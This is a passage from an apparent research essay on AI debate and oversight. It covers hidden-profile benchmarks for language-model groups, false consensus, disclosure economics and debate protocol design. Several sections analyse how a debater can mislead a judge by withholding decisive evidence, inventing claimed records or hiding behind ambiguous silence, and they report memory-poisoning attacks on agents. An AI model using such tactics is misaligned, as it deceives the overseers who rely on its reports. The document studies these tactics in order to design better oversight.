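These categories only partly match the distinction between information-based disagreement and genuine inconsistency. Two pages with different totals for countries with same-sex marriage may both have been right when written, and they no longer conflict once each total is dated. "Conflicting opinions" includes moral disagreements that shared evidence may never settle, but also medical studies whose results might be reconciled by comparing their patients. Version 3 of the backup question fits "misinformation" best,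 since one record must be wrong, but the data contain only five such questions, too few to show whether models can recognise them.

Classifying a debate should be harder than classifying web pages. The models in this test were given extracts from every source, and the pages weren't written in reply to one another. A debate judge may have only the debaters' descriptions of their sources, and a losing debater has a reason to describe a real contradiction as a misunderstanding.

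No published experiment seems to have asked the judge of a debate to identify the kind of disagreement. In the closest work, the debaters look for the source of their disagreement. Asking judges this would have been pointless in the debates with assigned answers, because both debaters had the same evidence and the experimenters had arranged the contradiction. A useful test would have to mix such debates with debates between honest debaters who have seen different records, and score the judge both on telling the two kinds apart and on getting the answer right.

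## Systems that each hold part of the evidence

In 1985, the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced an experimental design called the hidden profile, in which group members all get the same shared facts and each also gets at least one fact that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, and the private facts reveal the right one only when combined. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

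Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models. In one task, four village leaders have to choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has a school with little privacy and a mudslide across its walking trails. Each leader also has one private fact:

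- the river is just below the bridge to West City;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town;
- a massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The river and the dam together rule out West City, because the bridge is about to flood. The truck and the fire together rule out East Town. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by its driveway.

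The leaders' facts don't contradict each other, so pooling them is straightforward. But before anyone speaks, all four leaders might favour East Town, the wrong answer. A debater gap can therefore lead to mistaken agreement as well as disagreement, and a judge who investigates only when the parties disagree would miss the mistaken agreement.

### How much a group fails to pool

A group that chooses East Town may have failed to share its facts, or it may have shared them and found the puzzle too hard. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues also gave single agents all the facts at once. The difference between an agent's accuracy with all the facts and the group's accuracy after discussion measures failed pooling:

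pooling gap = accuracy with full information − accuracy after discussion with split information

The table gives some of the results. The first two rows cover three tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, with groups of four, and the other rows cover all 65 tasks, with groups of three or four.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | Full information | Pooling gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
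| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 21.9 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 50.0 points |
| Average of 15 models | 8% to 22%, depending on the model | 30.1% | 80.7% | 50.6 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% | 31.0 points |

People gained 26 points from discussion, 54% of the 47.9 points they would have gained from full information. By the same measure, GPT-4.1 recovered 31% and Gemini-2.5-Pro 59%. Accuracy with full information didn't predict who would pool information well. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a gap of 75 points, the widest of the 15 models.

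People had 15 minutes to chat and earned a dollar for a right answer, plus another if the whole group got it right. The models had no incentive to hide information either. Rewards that discourage sharing, the main obstacle in Young's model, therefore can't explain these gaps.

The benchmark has a built-in bias. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept a task only if GPT-4.1 was right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time without them. This filter guarantees a wide gap between GPT-4.1's two scores before discussion, but it doesn't guarantee that discussion will fail to close the gap. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

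### What the agents left unsaid

A fact can fail to affect a group's decision because no agent shares it or because the agents don't use it once it is shared. In a further test on 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent include all its information in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was that they hadn't shared them.

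The starting figures are less reliable. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55% on the full benchmark, so 17.3% seems low for tasks drawn mostly at random from it. But the rise to 98.2% is large from either starting point.

Part of Gemini's trouble may also have been in using what other agents said. Gemini's accuracy rose to 71.3% when an extra agent summarised each round of discussion without adding any facts. GPT-4.1 reached only 24.1% with the same kind of summaries.

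An agent can't easily tell which facts to mention. The leader who knows about the dam has no way of telling that the others don't, and a leader who assumes everyone has read the same briefing has little reason to repeat it. The prompt also asked for replies of one or two sentences. Weaker groups often settled on an answer early, with remarks such as "I agree—let's choose East Town". Better groups noticed when a fact was new to them and asked for more.

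Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy on the three handwritten tasks to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Neither came close to the 73.3% that GPT-4.1 reached with full information. Longer discussions weren't a reliable remedy, since accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Larger groups mostly did worse:

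| GPT-4.1 agents in group | Tasks | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Each of the larger sizes had only five tasks, so the exact pattern could be due to the particular tasks used. But the same weakness is well known in people. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that human groups discussed shared facts substantially more than private ones and were less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information.

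Opposition, the basis of debate, brought out missing facts for some models but not all. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to dissent, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. With the same instruction, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had been sharing information well on those tasks.

A short procedure worked better than dissent alone. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two facts that mattered to the decision and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. On the 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80.0%, even though nobody told the agents that their facts differed. A debate could use the same two requirements, but the procedure as designed depends on agents that want the group to succeed.

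### Conversations under a word limit

In HiddenBench, each private fact fits in a sentence. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models on private information that is harder to put into words, such as photographs, chess positions and tables of people. Each model could send 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), spread evenly over a conversation of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns.

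In most of the games, accuracy stayed flat or fell when the players had 16 turns instead of two. On a task with questions about two pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode went from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16. With two turns, one player describes what it has and the other answers. With 16, the players could spread the same description over several messages, so extra turns should never hurt, and they should help players who ask good questions. The comparison doesn't include a player who sees everything, so it measures how well models use a conversation rather than how much information they fail to pool.

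The models often stopped too soon. On a task where one player had to identify the other's photograph, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average. In the chess game, the thinking models accepted right proposals far more often than wrong ones, so excessive agreeableness wasn't the main reason for failure. People succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on a similar photograph task, using about 60 words per conversation, though they spoke aloud and had no word limit.

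Two of the published conversations show how partial information can look like contradiction. In one, Alice and Bob have positions from different moments of the same chess game and must work out whose is earlier. They report the white king on different squares, and both are right because the king moved between the two moments. They can use this difference to put the positions in order.

In the other conversation, each player has a table of people, and they must find the one person who is in both. Alice says she knows someone at Tesla whose star sign is Leo, then asks about an Ethan at Tesla who likes Miles Davis. Bob seems to think Ethan is the Leo, and replies that the Leos he knows at Tesla have different names. But Alice had moved on to a different person, and her Leo is Isabella, who is also in Bob's table. Careless wording made the tables seem not to match when they did. Alice took two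 more turns to mention Isabella by name.

### Finding the crux

An overseer can ask two systems to look for the source of their disagreement instead of waiting for missing facts to come up. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* uses this method. Both models in its experiment saw the same multiple-choice question, and neither had a private document or clue, so there was no debater gap of the kind in HiddenBench. The paper uses "information asymmetry" to mean the models' different initial answers. The models may also have learned different facts in training, which the experiment doesn't control for.

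The questions came from three benchmarks of expert-level problems. The researchers kept 620 questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. They used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models.

In the standard debates, each model defends its first answer for five rounds. In disagreement resolution, each model reads the other's reasoning, lists every point where they conflict, and states whose argument is stronger on each point. It then keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when the models agree, or after five turns. The aim is either to reach agreement or to find a crux, the disputed premise, step or sub-question that the conflict depends on.

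One of the questions asks for an intermediate result in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. Claude answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, and in the debate it offered 3 × 7 + 3 = 24 as a solution. The crux is whether that solution uses all four numbers, and even a weak judge can count that it uses only three. Exchanging records couldn't have helped because both models already had the full question.

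The table gives average accuracy over 12 combinations of benchmark, judge and pair of models.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger model of each pair, alone | 64.6% |

On each question, exactly one of the two models was right, so a judge who chose between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Standard debate did no better than that. Disagreement resolution did clearly better, but a judge who knew which model was stronger and always chose its answer would have done better still.

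To test whether the weaker model was simply giving in to the stronger one, the researchers took a sample in which each model was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still averaged about 59% over the 12 combinations, against about 42% for debate, so deference to the stronger model can't be the whole explanation. On the hardest benchmark with GPT-4o and Claude, however, the method scored only about 38%, while judges who read two separate arguments scored about 57%. Its advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges.

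The models hardly ever ended with an isolated crux. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, they agreed in 607 of 619 completed exchanges, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of those. The judge's final answers were right only 63% of the time, so more than a third of the agreements must have been on the wrong answer. The paper calls this an agreement trap.

The models' stated confidence would have done little to help the judge spot wrong answers. Models could report low, medium or high confidence. The researchers converted these levels to probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, then averaged the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The four models scored between 0.07 and 0.14 when right and between 0.41 and 0.55 when wrong, so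 they must usually have reported high confidence whether they were right or wrong.

### What agreement leaves out

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that seeking consensus throws away information. In their model, a judge has to answer a yes-or-no question after reading the agents' messages. Agents who want to agree with each other drop the points on which they differ, so the judge sees only what survives. The paper's inequality is

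error rate with only the agreed messages ≥ error rate with all the messages

An ideal judge who reads only what the agents agree on will be wrong at least as often as one who reads everything, and more often if the missing disagreements would sometimes have changed the verdict.

Suppose the judge in the backup example starts with even odds of success and failure. A and B agree on a point that is twice as likely to be true if the backup succeeded. B also makes a point that A disputes, and that point is six times as likely to be true if the backup failed. If the two points are independent given the outcome, the odds of success are 2:6, a probability of 25%, and the judge should answer no. If B drops its point to avoid disagreeing with A, the odds are 2:1, a probability of 67%, and the judge answers yes.

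Now suppose B's point is only 1.5 times as likely to be true if the backup failed. The odds are then 2:1.5, or a 57% chance of yes, so the judge still answers yes. Without the point, the judge gives the same answer but is overconfident.

The inequality is related to Blackwell's result about garbled evidence, since removing messages can't give an ideal judge new information. This doesn't mean weak judges should read everything. The inequality is compatible with the disagreement-resolution experiment, where the judges were right less than 20% of the time on their own. A judge that weak may be misled by a persuasive wrong argument that an ideal judge would discount.

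Chen and colleagues tested their argument by having pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's responses. They tried competitive debate, consensus-seeking and a collaborative method. In the collaborative method, debaters add missing evidence, concede good points and name weaknesses in their own claims, while software checks their quotations. Unlike consensus-seeking, this method leaves remaining disagreements in the transcript for a judge. The table gives average F2 scores, which penalize missed errors more than false alarms. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0.

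| GPT-4o-mini's partner | Partner alone | Competitive debate | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.3 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 62.4 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |

Both cooperative methods did slightly better than GPT-4o-mini alone when its partner had similar ability, but worse when the partner was much weaker, and the drop was larger with consensus-seeking. The researchers report that strong agents gave up correct judgments to reach agreement, and that the outcome of disputed cases under consensus-seeking depended little on which side was right.

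These scores penalise false alarms only lightly. In one run on maths problems, judging by its figures, the collaborative method caught every error, but about a third of its alarms were false. The differences between the two cooperative methods are also small. The experiment provides stronger evidence that consensus can discard useful disagreement than it does for any particular replacement.

The collaborative method also skips the discussion if the models' first answers match, and the disagreement-resolution experiment left such questions out. Skipping it saves effort when the models have the same evidence, but would be a mistake in a hidden profile, because four leaders who all start by choosing East Town have the greatest need to talk.

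### When a false consensus looks like a resolution

The way researchers describe agents to each other can lead them to agree. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, told groups of three models how much they liked, trusted or influenced one another, and changed nothing else about the discussion. On questions with a right answer, groups told that all their relations were positive were usually less accurate than groups told nothing about their relations. In some conditions, the groups with positive relations agreed more often, but the answers they agreed on were less likely to be correct.

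To detect this, Shen and colleagues measure how often a group is right when it reaches consensus on a question it first disagreed on. Suppose two groups each start out divided on 100 questions. One agrees on 50 of them and is right on 40, while the other agrees on 80 and is right on 48. The second group has more agreements and more right answers, so it would look better to someone counting agreements, but it also agrees on 32 wrong answers, compared with 10 for the first group. A judge who trusts consensus would accept all 32.

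An overseer without an answer key has to look at how the systems reached agreement, because they can reach the same answer in different ways. Suppose A and B discuss the backup and both end by answering yes. B may have changed its answer because its listing doesn't cover the folder in A's log, which resolves the disagreement. B may instead have deferred to A without looking at the listing again. Or B may have deferred even though its complete listing of the right folder is empty, in which case the two records still conflict but the systems have stopped discussing the conflict.

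Even sincere agreement can hide a contradiction. If A says yes because it thinks the file is in the new folder, and B says yes because it thinks the same file is in the old one, at least one is wrong about where to find it. Shi and colleagues similarly note that two agents may prefer the same action for different reasons.

The lists of conflicts that the models write during disagreement resolution could help an overseer tell these cases apart. If B's list records that A's log showed it a new folder, the overseer can check that claim. If it records only that A's argument was stronger, B may not have learned anything about the backup. According to the paper's appendix, however, the judge receives the models' final positions, which might no longer mention the point that B gave up. *BASIS* (2026), which reuses the HiddenBench tasks, includes a prompt that could make the lists more useful. The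 prompt instructs agents to consider what the others may know or lack, to separate reported observations from interpretations, and not to treat disagreement as deception. In version 3, B would then have to record an empty listing as an observation, whatever it concluded about the backup.

An overseer with access to all the records can also repeat HiddenBench's comparison on a single case by giving them all to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy chooses North Hill after the four leaders have agreed on East Town, the leaders probably never combined their facts. The check is much weaker when the agents had the same evidence from the start, as in the disagreement-resolution experiment. A fresh copy can then only attempt the question again, so the overseer has to test the crux directly, as a judge could by counting the numbers in 3 × 7 + 3.

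## Lies, withheld evidence and rules of disclosure

Unlike the village leaders in HiddenBench, debaters who want to win have a reason to deceive, so a judge who hears two of them contradict each other may suspect a lie. That suspicion should be weaker the more often honest debaters would contradict each other anyway.

### When a contradiction is evidence of a lie

Suppose two experts answer the same yes-or-no question. Each receives a private signal that is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both report honestly, they contradict each other whenever exactly one signal is wrong, which has a probability of

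2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that exactly one expert lies by reporting the reverse of its signal. The lie produces a contradiction if the two signals match, which they do 82% of the time. Over 1,000 questions, the judge can expect 41 contradictions that involve a lie (50 × 0.82) and 171 that don't (950 × 0.18). Only about 19% of the 212 contradictions involve a lie.

If c is the chance that honest experts contradict each other and ℓ is the chance of a lie before anyone has spoken, then

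P(lie | contradiction) = ℓ(1 − c) / [ℓ(1 − c) + (1 − ℓ)c]

The table keeps ℓ at 5% and varies the quality of the signals.

| How often each signal is wrong | Honest experts contradict each other | Chance of a lie, given a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 19% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 2% | 72% |
| Never | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, both experts have identical, error-free information, so only a lie can make their reports differ. Few real debates meet that condition, because two debaters who read the same listing may still misread it, and the calculation counts an honest misreading as an error. The formula also assumes that both signals bear on the question in the same way. That assumption fails in version 1 of the backup question, where both records are correct but the honest answers conflict. If B had reversed its answer there, it would have agreed with A.

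When experts tend to make the same errors, a contradiction between them is stronger evidence of a lie. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, honest experts contradict each other only 9% of the time, and the chance of a lie after a contradiction rises from 19% to 35%.

Even then, the judge doesn't know which expert lied. Counting contradictions over many questions is also slow. If signals are wrong 10% of the time, the occasional lies raise the contradiction rate from 18% to about 21%, and the judge would need nearly 600 questions for that difference to reach two standard errors. Looking at the signals is much quicker, because an expert who saw "yes" and reported "no" has misreported, however unreliable the signal was.

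### What opposed interests bring to light

Economists distinguish cheap talk, in which a party can freely make claims that nobody can check, from disclosure, in which it backs its claims with evidence the listener can verify. A party in a disclosure model can withhold documents but not forge them.

A judge can sometimes work out what a debater is hiding, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose A has tested a backup and found that it restores 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the files, each equally likely, and A wants the judge to think well of the backup. If the judge took silence to mean the average result, 62.5%, A would show a result of 75% or 100%. Silence would then mean 25% or 50%, an average of 37.5%, so A would show a 50% result as well. A would then hide only a 25% result, so a judge who follows this reasoning knows that silence means 25%.

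It stops if A might have no test result. If there is a 50% chance that A never ran the test, the judge's best estimate after silence is about 54%, and A can withhold a result of 25% or 50% because the judge may think there was no test. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) makes the same point about costly checks, which also leave silence ambiguous. Silence is ambiguous too when only the holder of a document knows the cost of disclosing it, such as the harm from revealing customers' names. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models these private costs and finds that uncertainty about them can even lead parties to disclose unfavourable news.

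Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between parties with verifiable information brings out all of that information. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker reasons well about strategy and knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. A decision-maker without those advantages generally can't rely on competition, but can do so more safely if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

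Debaters in a zero-sum game fully meet that last condition. A fact that would change the verdict helps one of them, and that debater wants the judge to see it. But debaters can't reveal facts they don't have, and with a debater gap, the only one who has a decisive fact may be the debater it would defeat.

The same gap limits a result that requires less proof. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied informed parties who speak in turn and can prove only some of their claims. If the decision-maker knows that the parties want different decisions, it can make full and correct inferences with surprisingly little provability, because one of the parties always has a reason to correct a mistaken inference. Suppose the backup could be in any of ten folders and A falsely names folder 7. B only has to prove that folder 7 is empty, not where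 the backup is.

An earlier paper, Lipman and Seppi's *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, assumes that each party's payoff depends on the decision and not directly on its own information. That fits debaters rewarded only for winning. The paper also assumes that the parties are informed, which may not fit. If B can't open folder 7, it can't correct the judge about the contents, even if it has reason to.

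### When nobody can prove anything

Much of what debaters tell a judge about their private records is cheap talk. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) consider two biased experts who both know the true state of the world. A lone expert withholds a substantial amount of information. Adding a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but it can help if their biases are opposed. Debaters have opposed biases but lack the experts' perfect information. Even with perfect information, no equilibrium in the model reveals everything.

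Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that two experts can reveal everything, even with a large conflict of interest, if the decision has more than one dimension. Battaglini's 1999 draft starts with the one-dimensional case, in which both experts know the true state and report at the same time. Suppose the right budget differs from last year's by at most 10 in either direction, one expert wants 3 more than the right amount, and the other wants 4 less. An equilibrium in which both tell the truth exists if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than 10, and only then. Here they add up to 7, so there is one.

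That equilibrium depends on what the policy maker does with contradictory reports. Since honest experts never contradict each other in this model, the policy maker can interpret a contradiction in whatever way makes lying unprofitable, for example by assuming the right amount is at one extreme. Battaglini doesn't consider this plausible. If there is even a tiny chance that an expert has observed the wrong state, honest experts can contradict each other, and the policy maker has to respond with a sensible estimate. An expert can then gain by shading its report, and the truthful equilibrium disappears.

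Battaglini notes that the policy maker could get the truth more easily by committing to a choice that is bad for everyone whenever the reports disagree. People who train AI systems can make such a commitment because they fix the reward rule before the debate. But a rule that penalised both debaters for every contradiction would penalise honest experts with 10% error rates in 18% of cases, and it would penalise A and B in version 1 even though both their records are correct. The debate would also stop being zero-sum, because no outcome of a zero-sum game is bad for both sides.

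With two dimensions, the policy maker can avoid interpreting contradictions. Suppose the policy maker must set budgets for storage and security. Expert 1 wants too much spent on security but agrees with the policy maker about storage, while expert 2 wants too much spent on storage but agrees about security. The policy maker asks expert 1 only about storage and expert 2 only about security. Neither has a reason to lie, and their reports can't conflict because they are about different things. For other biases, the policy maker can find a suitable pair of questions unless both experts' ideal outcomes and the policy maker's own all fall on one line.

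In a standard debate, the debaters' interests do fall along one line, because one wants the judge to say yes and the other wants no. An overseer could still use the idea by asking each system about things in which it has no stake. For instance, before assigning sides, the overseer could ask which folders each system's records cover.

Battaglini's later paper, *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (2004), gives the experts noisy private signals, which is closer to the calculation above. Full revelation is never possible in this setting, but the decision-maker can get close to it as the signals become more precise or the number of experts grows. A debate with two debaters can rely only on more precise signals, and precision doesn't help if a debater's record covers the wrong folder.

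### Why a debater hides a fact or invents one

Suppose A's log shows that the backup job finished but not where it wrote the file. B, who is arguing that the backup failed, has an empty listing of the old folder and a notice that backups moved to a new folder last week. A would want to show the notice but has never seen it. If B showed it, both sides would have to accept that the listing doesn't show whether the backup failed, and the dispute would end.

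Suppose the judge sides with B 70% of the time without the notice and 30% of the time with it. Disclosure would then lower B's chance of winning by 40 percentage points. Because B gains nothing from a better joint answer, any advantage from withholding the notice is enough to tempt it, with no threshold like Young's to exceed. B can also withhold the notice without saying anything false. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

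Hammond and colleagues describe a possible remedy in which agents with partly shared interests reveal private information on condition that doing so won't leave them worse off. Nobody can promise B that in a zero-sum debate, because B loses if the notice changes the verdict.

A dishonest debater may instead have a motive to claim evidence it doesn't have. Such a claim is hard for the opponent to refute, and if it is contradicted, the debater can blame a faulty source. A judge who thinks that both debaters' sources are wrong 1% of the time should put the chance of a lie at 72% after a contradiction. If the liar can persuade the judge that the sources are wrong 10% of the time, the judge's estimate should fall to 19%.

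Honest debaters also claim to have private evidence, so the judge can't ignore such claims, but can ask to see the record. Suppose a debater cites a private log, and the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the debater invented it. Honest debaters can produce their logs nine times out of ten, and debaters who invented theirs never can. If this debater fails to produce the log, the chance that it was invented rises to 53%. This is strong grounds for investigation, but almost half of the debaters who fail to produce a log would be honest.

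### What a document can prove

Some claims need only a document. Others need information that no debater can supply.

| Claim | What the debater can show | What the judge still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| "The log names the new folder" | The log | That the entry is accurate |
| "The old folder has no new file" | A listing of the folder | That the listing is complete and recent |
| "The text never mentions a dispute" | The whole text | Nothing, if the judge can read all of it |
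| "I have the notice" | The notice | When the debater received it |
| "I had not seen the notice" | Nothing | The whole claim |
| "I have nothing else" | Nothing | The whole claim |

A debater can prove that it has a document by showing it, but it can't prove that it lacks one. Even if it shows ten documents, it might be withholding an eleventh. To check a debater's claim that it lacks a document, the judge needs a record, kept by someone else, of which documents the debater could open.

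Mahmud and colleagues built a game called MixTalk to study language models that combine checkable claims with uncheckable ones. A sender has private information and tries to influence a receiver's estimate of it. The receiver can pay to check some of the claims. The sender is penalised if a perfectly reliable check contradicts a claim, but omissions don't bring this penalty. In one example, a sender making an insurance claim reports a genuine laboratory test but omits the patient's risk factors. The receiver notices the omission but misinterprets it, and assesses the insurance claim too favourably.

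The researchers ran tournaments between five models in recruitment, insurance and used-car sales. The senders shifted between fabricating, exaggerating and omitting as the information became easier or harder to verify. Models that did well as senders often did worse as receivers. A judge who checks every document may therefore get fewer fabrications and more omissions. A model that argues a case well may also not notice what someone else has left out.

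### What a protocol has to supply

The judge needs to know where a claim came from to tell a misreported record, as in version 2, from a faulty one, as in version 3. Each claim should therefore come with its source, including the source's version and time.

*Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when software removes a conflict before the debaters see it. Three agents answered questions using a shared memory, in which the researchers had planted false entries that contradicted true ones. Each false entry had a later date, so a rule that trusted the newest entry would choose the false one. In one condition, the software ranked the conflicting entries and passed on only the highest-ranked one. In the other, it passed on all of them, along with who wrote each entry, how much evidence supported it and whether a later entry had replaced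 it.

Showing the agents the conflict raised the average score from 0.12 to 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well an answer's words match the correct answer's. Successful attacks fell from 22 to 7 out of 122. The extra material added only about 2% to the text the system used. But the experiment doesn't isolate the value of provenance, because the agents received the competing claims and the information about their origins together.

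The contradictions also had to reach the agents. When the software considered only 40 memory entries per question, it retrieved 12 of 51 planted contradictions, and the gain on the affected questions was just 0.08. With 200 entries, it retrieved 40 of the 51.

The researchers' trust filter applied the same kind of information automatically and did harm. It favoured entries about things already in the memory. All of the planted lies met that test, because they reused familiar names, but only 53% of the true answers did. The filter rejected 3 of the 122 lies and lowered the score by 0.075, mainly because it also marked true entries as out of date. Provenance is safer as evidence for the judge to examine than as a score that decides in advance which entries to trust.

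An overseer can also make claims traceable by dividing the documents among the agents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) gives each document to a separate agent, so every first answer has a single known source. This requires as many agents as documents. From the second round, the agents also read a summary of everyone's answers, so later claims may draw on more than one document.

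An access log shows whether both debaters could have seen the evidence. The software that runs the debate should keep it, since the debaters have an interest in what it shows. If only B opened the notice, only B can be faulted for not mentioning it. If both opened every relevant record, missing documents can't explain their disagreement, and the judge can look for the cause in the wording of the question, random variation, reasoning or falsehood. If they opened different records, a swap test could be limited to those that only one of them had. Keeping the log requires extra monitoring, and the log may itself be sensitive. It also omits what a model learned in training and can't show whether the model attended to a file it opened.

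Once the judge knows what each debater has, it can enforce a duty to disclose. In the earlier example, if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, B expects +0.4 if it hides the notice and −0.4 if it shows it. If the only penalty for hiding it is losing the debate, audits have to catch B more than 57% of the time for disclosure to be its better choice. If B scores −5 when caught, catching it 15% of the time is enough. A heavy penalty would also fall on honest debaters who had overlooked a record or misjudged its relevance.

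Searching for evidence that must be disclosed in court can be expensive. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a dispute over MiDAS, an automated system that Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The state's technology department said compliance could cost more than $1 million, and the agency estimated $1.5 million for a legal review of contractors' emails alone. The court didn't accept these costs as grounds for withholding the material. It held that whoever controlled the data had the main duty to propose where to search and which terms to use. A debate protocol could likewise require each system's operator to list the available records, so that the opponent doesn't have to guess what to ask for. If the disagreement ends once both sides have disclosed everything, it came from differing information.

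Debaters also need a separate "not in my sources" answer. It helps them avoid presenting silence as denial, although the oracle in the forum experiment made that mistake even with such an answer available. In version 1, B could give this answer about the new folder, which would suggest to the judge that the debaters have different information. The answer is easy to add, but a debater can also use it to withhold what it knows. The judge should check it against the access record and ask again if the debater had opened a source that covers the point.

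Finally, somebody with all the evidence, such as a judge or a fresh copy of a model, has to check whether the records themselves conflict, because neither debater can do so alone. This takes a lot of reading. In the shared-memory experiments, agents that received the whole conversation scored 0.50 on one set of questions, against 0.30 for agents that received only retrieved passages, but they used about 147,000 tokens per question instead of 6,400.

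*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers a debate in which one side, the prover, has private evidence for its claim and the opponent doesn't. It extends an impossibility result to show that, under its assumptions, which include an honest opponent with limited computing power, no general method lets the prover win its case while keeping the evidence hidden from an opponent and a judge who may cooperate with each other.

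An overseer could instead have a trusted third party, or a model in a sealed computing environment, examine the evidence and release only the finding, but the debaters would still have to hand the evidence over. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) tested ten models in a setting described to them as secure, with and without technical proof. Seven disclosed more when given the proof, with the largest increase in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other three disclosed less, and GPT-4o's drop was larger than any model's increase. An overseer would have to test how each model responds to such proof before relying on it.
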